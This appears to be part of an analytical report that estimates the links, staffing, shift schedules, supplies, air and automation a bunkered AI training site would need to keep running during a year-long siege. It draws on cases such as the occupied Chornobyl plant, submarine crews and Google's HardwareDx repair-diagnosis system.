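Backup cables often fail together. A research network's hub in southern Brazil had four 100 Gbit/s circuits, one of them through Uruguay, from three suppliers. During the floods of May 2024, landslides took down all four for 11 hours, according to *Analyzing the Effect of an Extreme Weather Event on Telecommunications* (2025). Submarine cables averaged 199 faults a year from 2010 to 2023 (TeleGeography's *Is It Sabotage?*), and fishing gear and anchors are common causes. Some events damage several cables at once, and *Disjoint in Name Only* (2026) lists such incidents in 2024 in the Red Sea, off West Africa, off East Africa and in the Baltic.

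Figures for wartime repairs are scarce, but a few cases suggest that getting access takes longer than the work itself. After the Red Sea cables were cut in February 2024, repair ships waited months for permission to work in Yemeni waters. A communications blackout in Gaza in January 2024 lasted about a week, and the operator Paltel said Israeli fire had killed two of its technicians during repairs. At Zaporizhzhia, too, getting access to the power line took longer than repairing it. A bunker's crew can splice a cable inside its perimeter in a few hours, but a break ten kilometers down the road would have to wait until the road was safe.

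### Satellite, radio and the finished model

At one byte per parameter, a finished model with 2 trillion parameters takes up 2 TB. Over the satellite link, sending it takes

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ (200 × 10⁶ bits per second) = 80,000 seconds, or 22 hours.

| Link | Rate | Compressed update, 55 GB | Finished model, 2 TB | Training data, 400 TB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One wavelength in a fiber | 800 Gbit/s | Under a second | 20 seconds | 67 minutes |
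| Microwave relay | 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 4.4 hours | 37 days |
| Good satellite link | 200 Mbit/s | 37 minutes | 22 hours | 185 days |
| Upload from an ordinary satellite terminal | 20 Mbit/s | 6 hours | 9 days | 5 years |
| Shortwave radio | 10 kbit/s | 1.4 years | 51 years | 10,000 years |

Satellite and microwave links can replace fiber for sending a model out, but not for bringing in a large stock of data or for training in lockstep. Upload speed matters most, and ordinary satellite terminals upload far more slowly than they download, so a site would need about ten to send the model in a day. Shortwave radio is enough for messages and small software fixes, and a 50-megabyte firmware fix would take 11 hours to send this way. All these links need an antenna with a view of the sky or the next relay, so the antennas must be outside the rock. They are small enough for the site to store dozens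 of spares.

If people can still leave the site, one of them can carry the model out on a pocket-sized drive, so a rival that cut every fiber would delay the model's use by only hours or days. The cut would hardly slow a pretraining run that had its data on site.

Backups are a stronger reason to keep a link. A full checkpoint takes 32 minutes to send over a 100 Gbit/s connection but 11 days by satellite. A site can send out an encrypted copy every day until it loses its fiber. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) reports that Amazon customers in the Gulf who were legally required to keep their data inside the country couldn't move it abroad to restore their services. A government that keeps its only copy in one bunker for secrecy takes a similar risk.

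A model that never leaves the site can still be useful, because the GPUs that trained it can also run it. If each of the 12,500 servers generates 10,000 tokens a second, the output is about 4 Gbit/s, 20 times what the satellite link can carry. But much of that output would be intermediate reasoning that nobody outside needs to read. A thousand-word answer takes about five seconds to send even by shortwave radio. A government that wanted advice, code or weapon designs would get most of the model's value even through a very slow link.

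A company that sells access to millions of users would get almost none of the cluster's value over a very slow link. With no link at all, the model can only help the people inside or do research on its own successor, and an owner outside gains nothing until the siege ends or someone brings the results out.

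## People on site: numbers, skills and relief

The reference site would need about 150 staff, who would have to live there during a siege and work about 72 hours a week. A year's food for them weighs about 100 tonnes, the same as the diesel the generators burn in three hours. Giving the crew rest, and keeping them healthy when nobody can replace them, is much harder than feeding them.

### Staffing at today's AI data centers

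Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is a useful comparison because its staff and size are public. Microsoft (2025) projected about 500 employees and contractors at the first building by the end of 2026. By June it already had nearly 550 full-time employees, according to Microsoft (2026). Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates that the building's computers draw 369 megawatts, so there are about 1.5 employees per megawatt. At that ratio, the reference site would employ about 220 people.

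Two other ways of scaling the figure give more. Much of the work depends on the number of parts, and Epoch AI's estimate of Fairwater's computing power implies about 180,000 GPUs, or three employees for every thousand. The reference site would then need about 310. Some jobs also exist at any size. Microsoft expects about 800 employees once a second building opens, and Epoch AI projects 737 megawatts for the two together. The second building therefore adds only 250 people for 368 megawatts. A straight line through the two points gives

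staff = 300 + 0.68 × megawatts,

or about 400 people at 150 megawatts and 980 at 1 gigawatt. Two points are little to draw a line through, and one of them is a projection.

Figures from other sites vary even more. A typical data center supports fewer than 200 local jobs, according to the US Chamber of Commerce (cited in Fortune, 2026). Pitcock (2026), a senior vice president at the cloud company Oracle, writes in *AI Data Centers Create Local Jobs* that its AI sites typically employ more than a thousand people. Oracle (2025) promised nearly 1,700 on-site jobs for the campus in Abilene, Texas, and its nearby expansion, while Texas Standard reported about 300 permanent jobs at the complex. The two counts probably cover different buildings and employers, and companies have a reason to quote high numbers to the towns where they build.

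None of these figures describes a siege crew. They include people who install new hardware and others whose work could wait, but they leave out staff who work elsewhere, such as the engineers who watch the training run. They also leave out round-the-clock cooks and mechanics for engines that run every day, because ordinary data centers don't need them.

### The day's work

Turyshev's orbital model implies about 29 unplanned replacements a day for a site of this size, which is a rough upper limit on repairs. About ten of these would be computer units, nine storage modules and four optical transceivers. The failure rates used for the reference site give 8 to 21 failed GPUs and transceivers a day, not counting drives, memory and power supplies.

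The orbital figure transfers poorly to a bunker. Turyshev chose the failure rates as design targets rather than measuring them. Removing hardware that exists only in orbit, such as solar panels and flight controls, would cut the total by only about 6%. A bigger difference is that a robot in orbit replaces a whole 5-kilowatt unit when one part fails, whereas a technician on the ground can often replace just the part. The model also omits diesel engines and work that uses no spare part, such as reseating a transceiver or cleaning a fiber.

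To turn repairs into working hours, assume that each of the 29 replacements takes two technicians two hours, including the test afterwards. Add 40 lighter jobs of an hour each and 14 GPUs that the workshop moves between circuit boards, at four hours apiece. The total is

116 + 40 + 56 = 212 hours a day,

enough to keep nine people busy around the clock. Twelve on duty would leave some slack for bad days.

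The engines need almost as many people. Six oil changes a day, at six hours of labor each, take 36 hours. Repairs take another 67, with 1.4 engine failures a day and two mechanics working on each for 24 hours. Together, this work occupies four or five people at any time, and others have to watch the controls, manage the fuel and maintain the switchgear.

| Job | Work during a siege | On duty at any hour |
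|---|---|---|
| Server, fiber and workshop technicians | Replace, clean and salvage parts | 12 |
| Engine mechanics and electricians | Service generators, fuel pumps and switchgear | 10 |
| Cooling and water engineers | Maintain pumps, test coolant, run wells and towers | 4 |
| Cluster, network and storage operators | Restart the run, reroute traffic, manage checkpoints | 5 |
| Researchers and training engineers | Watch the model's progress and trace silent errors | 4 |
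| Guards | Control entrances, patrol, fight fires | 12 |
| Doctor and nurse | Treat illness and injuries | 2 |
| Cooks, cleaners and storekeepers | Feed the crew and keep track of spares | 9 |
| Managers | Set priorities and ration supplies | 2 |
| **Total** | | **60** |

These numbers are judgments, except those for technicians and mechanics. The number of guards depends most on the circumstances, because a government that expects an assault would also station soldiers at the site.

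### Shifts

A week has 168 hours. If P posts need someone at all times and each person works h hours a week, the crew must have

N = P × 168 ÷ h

people.

| Shift pattern | Hours a week | People per post | Crew for 60 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary 40-hour week | 40 | 4.2 | 252 |
| 8-hour shifts, no days off | 56 | 3 | 180 |
| 12-hour shifts, one day off a week | 72 | 2.3 | 140 |
| 12-hour shifts, no days off | 84 | 2 | 120 |

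The 252 people on ordinary hours fall within the range of 220 to 400 that Fairwater's figures suggest. A 72-hour week would reduce that range to between 120 and 220. The estimates below assume 150 people on that schedule, including ten to cover for the sick. A 1-gigawatt site would need about 540 people, based on a straight line through Fairwater's two points.

Long shifts allow a smaller crew but lead to more mistakes. In industrial accident records, the risk per hour is about a quarter higher on 12-hour shifts than on 8-hour shifts, and it rises with each successive night shift. Lack of sleep has a similar effect. In laboratory tests, people who slept six hours a night for two weeks did about as badly on attention tasks as people who had missed a whole night's sleep, and most of the six-hour sleepers did not notice how impaired they were. In a data center, a tired technician may pull the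 wrong cable and stop a training run.

The 72-hour week would be hard to keep up for a year. Turyshev expects each crew member in orbit to do only 1,500 to 1,700 hours of technical work a year, or about 31 hours a week, because exercise, training, medical checks and housekeeping take up the rest. The bunker's cooks and cleaners would take over some of those chores, but 180 people on 8-hour shifts would be better for a siege expected to last a year. The extra 30 people would need only 20 more tonnes of food.

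### Food, water, beds and air

Turyshev cites a NASA planning figure of 1.82 kilograms of packaged food per person per day. Dried food weighs less but needs more water. The other quantities below are standard allowances, for a crew of 150:

| Supply | Per person per day | 30 days | 100 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packaged food | 1.82 kg | 8 t | 27 t | 100 t |
| Water for drinking and cooking | 4 liters | 18 m³ | 60 m³ | 220 m³ |
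| All water, with washing and toilets | 50 liters | 225 m³ | 750 m³ | 2,700 m³ |
| Oxygen, if the site is sealed | 0.84 kg | 4 t | 13 t | 46 t |
| Carbon dioxide to remove, if sealed | 1 kg | 5 t | 15 t | 55 t |

A year's food for the crew would fill about five trucks. The crew would use 7,500 liters of water a day, a thousandth of what the cooling towers take in, so any site that has wells for its towers has enough. A site with dry coolers would need a separate well or, to last a year, a tank slightly larger than an Olympic swimming pool. Almost all of this water becomes sewage, which the site must treat or store.

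People on opposite shifts can share a bunk, so 75 beds would be enough for a month. Sharing saves little space in a bunker of this size, though, and people sleep better in their own beds. At 10 square meters per person for sleeping, eating, washing and exercise, the living quarters would take up 1,500 square meters.

While the air shafts are open, the crew needs about 1.5 cubic meters of fresh air a second, less than a hundredth of what the diesel engines draw in. If the site closes its shafts, carbon dioxide becomes a problem before low oxygen does. The crew breathes out about 82 cubic meters of it a day. If the halls hold 100,000 cubic meters of air, the carbon dioxide concentration rises by 0.08 percentage points a day and passes 0.5%, a common workplace limit, in about six days. Oxygen would take about two weeks to fall from 20.9% to 19.5%, the usual lower limit for working without breathing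 equipment.

Nuclear submarines have made their own breathable air for decades. They split water into hydrogen and oxygen with electricity, and they pass the air through a liquid that absorbs carbon dioxide and releases it again when heated. Making oxygen for 150 people this way takes roughly 35 kilowatts, a negligible share of the site's 150 megawatts. Submarines pump the hydrogen and carbon dioxide overboard, but a fully sealed site would have to store them, including about 16 kilograms of explosive hydrogen a day. Submarine air also stays high in carbon dioxide, which averaged 0.35% in measurements on American missile submarines, about eight times the share outdoors.

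Medicine takes up little room, but the site needs someone who can perform surgery. About one person in a thousand gets appendicitis each year. In a crew of 150, the chance of at least one case is about 4% in 100 days and 14% in a year.

### What happens to crews without relief

| Crew | People | Time without relief | Did they choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York grid operators, 2020 | 37 | Several weeks | Yes |
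| Chornobyl nuclear plant, 2022 | About 210 | Almost 4 weeks | No |
| American missile submarine | About 155 | About 11 weeks on average | Yes |
| South Pole station in winter | About 40 | 8 to 9 months | Yes |

Chornobyl's last reactor closed in 2000, but the plant still stores spent fuel and radioactive waste. When Russian forces seized the site on 24 February 2022, the shift that had arrived the day before could not go home. The IAEA reported that, after a week, Ukraine's nuclear regulator was already describing the staff as exhausted and under psychological pressure, and that the loss of a power line had made routine maintenance difficult. After 13 days the staff still had food and water but only limited medicine, according to the IAEA's *Update 15* (2022). They had suspended work with nuclear material, and the regulator could reach them only by email.

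After nearly three weeks, the staff at Chernobyl stopped repairing and maintaining safety equipment, partly because of physical and psychological fatigue, the regulator told the IAEA. Relief began a week later. On the first day, 64 people left and 46 volunteers took over, according to World Nuclear News' *First Chernobyl staff rotate, after 25 days*. Those leaving had been at their workplaces for about 600 hours. The other technicians left the next day, except for 13 who declined to go, and most of the guards also stayed. Damaged roads and bridges had complicated the journey, according to the IAEA's *Update 28* (2022).

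The replacements also had to wait for relief. The IAEA's *Update 32* (2022) reports that Russian shelling of checkpoints in Slavutych, where many of the staff live, kept the next shift from reaching the plant. The Russian troops left on 31 March, but the next shift change took place in April, after the staff had gone three weeks without relief, according to the IAEA. Ukraine told the IAEA that radiation sensors remained out of service because the specialists who could fix them were not there.

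Chornobyl's staff could stop maintenance without an immediate accident because the nuclear fuel had been cooling for more than 20 years. At the reference site, stopping maintenance would cause problems sooner, because even twenty spare engines would last only about two weeks.

Volunteers have lasted much longer. In spring 2020, 37 people moved into trailers at the two control centers of New York's grid operator so that Covid-19 could not infect all its qualified staff at once. They worked 12-hour shifts, and the grid ran normally. Demand was low that spring, which made the work easier. The volunteers also knew their employer could send them home if necessary.

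Missile submarines are the closest match in crew size and working hours. Their crews are trained volunteers, and each American boat has two crews that take turns, so the sailors know roughly when they will be relieved. American submariners used to live on an 18-hour day, with six hours on watch and twelve off, which the body clock cannot follow. The Navy switched to a 24-hour day in the mid-2010s. British patrols have become much longer because few boats are available, and one reportedly lasted more than 200 days from 2024 into 2025. Food usually limits the length of a patrol, since the reactor supplies power, air and fresh water.

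Antarctic stations show how isolation affects a crew over most of a year. Aircraft normally cannot reach the South Pole between February and October, and the winter crew is healthy, well paid and screened in advance. Many still sleep badly, grow irritable and have trouble concentrating. About one in twenty develops symptoms serious enough for a psychiatric diagnosis, which would be seven or eight people in a crew of 150.

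These cases do not show the effect of time alone. The Chornobyl staff worked under armed occupation, and many had families in a town under fire, so fear and poor rest probably exhausted them more than the number of days did. Volunteers in Antarctica went ten times as long without relief and kept their stations running. A bunker's crew would fall between the two. They might be volunteers with proper beds, but they would not know when the siege would end, and their families might be in danger. Moving the families to a safe place beforehand could help the crew as much as an extra month of food.

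### Skills that only one person has

A crew can have enough people and still lose an essential skill. Suppose the run depends on 20 specialties, such as rebuilding fuel injectors or tracing silent data errors, and each person has a 3% chance of falling seriously ill or leaving during 100 days. If only one person knows each specialty, the chance of keeping all of them is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 54%.

If two people know each one, the chance rises to (1 − 0.03²)²⁰, or about 98%. Cross-training can provide this backup without 20 extra people, since an electrician can learn to clean fibers and a network operator can learn to restart the storage system. The Chornobyl plant took a similar precaution after its first relief by giving the new shift two supervisors instead of the usual one.

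The calculation treats illnesses as independent, but a stomach virus in a shared kitchen could put half the crew in bed at once. Splitting the crew into two groups with separate quarters and kitchens would limit an outbreak.

### Automated diagnosis

Identifying the faulty part takes more skill than replacing it. A modern AI server has over 100 replaceable parts, and one fault can cause symptoms in several of them. *HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Google uses to choose which part to replace. It represents each server as a network of connected parts and attaches test results, sensor readings and error messages to them. A neural network then estimates the probability that each part is faulty, and the software gives a technician the first step, such as unplugging a processor and plugging it back in. The server is then retested, and the cycle repeats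 until it passes or, after too many failed attempts, the case goes to an expert.

Google has used HardwareDx in production for six months across more than 50 clusters. The researchers tested it by randomly assigning servers either to the new system or to the hundreds of handwritten rules it was replacing:

| | H100 servers | Google's own AI chips (TPUs) |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs in the test | 225 | 2,567 |
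| Reduction in average repair time | 18.3% (± 7.6) | 16.1% (± 2.6) |
| Diagnosed automatically, old rules | 83.1% | 72.9% |
| Diagnosed automatically, HardwareDx | 93.9% | 82.8% |

The margins are standard errors, so the true reduction for H100 servers could be from about 3% to 33%. The last two rows matter more in a siege. At 29 repairs a day, the number needing an expert would fall from about five to about two. A good diagnosis also saves spares. When several GPUs in a server went missing at once, HardwareDx recommended repairing the shared connection in 76% of cases and the GPUs themselves in only 8.5%.

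HardwareDx would help a besieged site less if the site's hardware were new. It diagnosed 72% of repair cases correctly when Nvidia's H200 came out, and 94% four months later, after learning from more repairs. At a sealed site, it could learn only from that site's failures. It also doesn't shorten the slowest parts of a repair. Tests run for many hours, and Wen and colleagues write that waiting for a technician takes even longer.

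### Robots and AI agents

Google's TPU clusters also use optical circuit switches, which steer light with tiny mirrors to redirect fiber links without anyone moving a cable. But somebody still has to clean dirty connectors and replace dead transceivers. In 2024, Microsoft researchers described prototype robots that handle transceivers and clean fiber ends. Replacing a GPU tray is harder because the tray is heavy and may have coolant connections that must not leak. Operators do not seem to have published results from robots doing this routinely in a working cluster.

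In Turyshev's model, unplanned repairs would take such robots 87 to 172 hours per megawatt per year, or 36 to 71 hours a day at 150 megawatts. Each robot works about 3,500 useful hours a year, and Turyshev would keep it busy for at most 60 to 70% of that time so that repairs don't pile up. The reference site would therefore need five to twelve robots. People would still do some planned work and any repairs the robots could not finish. This would take an estimated 23 to 90 hours per megawatt per year, or two to nine technicians working orbital hours. The estimate assumes hardware designed for robots, but H100 servers were not designed for them.

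Reliability is a bigger obstacle than speed. If robots completed 99% of repairs, a person would have to step in every three or four days; at 99.9%, a person would have to step in about every five weeks. A robot would have to complete about 3,000 repairs in a row without a failure to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand. The reference site would need more than 100 days to generate that many repairs, so the operators would have to test the robots on other clusters first.

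Software already does much of the work of restarting runs, but the Microsoft system described in *SIGMA* still needs on-call engineers for unfamiliar faults and Azure's internal systems for hardware repairs. A besieged site would need its own substitutes for both.

AI agents can also take over some of the monitoring. OpenAI said in February 2026 that its researchers had used early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug that model's own training run. Engineers still read the results. An agent inside a bunker would have to run on the site's own computers, preferably on a few servers outside the training cluster, since it would be most useful when the cluster had stopped. It might also guide a guard or a cook through a simple repair, which would make cross-training easier.

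| Technology | Status | Work it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Automated diagnosis | Deployed at Google | Choosing which part to replace |
| Automated restart | Deployed at Microsoft and elsewhere | Isolating faulty servers and restarting runs |
| Optical circuit switches | Deployed at Google | Moving cables to reroute links |
| AI agents that watch runs | In use with human supervision | Reading logs and tracing errors |
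| Robots that clean or reseat optics | Demonstrated as prototypes | Cleaning fibers and reseating transceivers |
| Robots that replace GPU trays | No published results from routine use | Most server repairs |

Even if software took over all nine posts for operators and researchers, and robots did the work of all twelve technicians, the site would still have 39 posts. On the 72-hour schedule, that means a crew of about 90, or somewhat fewer because there would be fewer people to feed. Most of them would be guards, cooks, cleaners, and mechanics for the 60 diesel engines.
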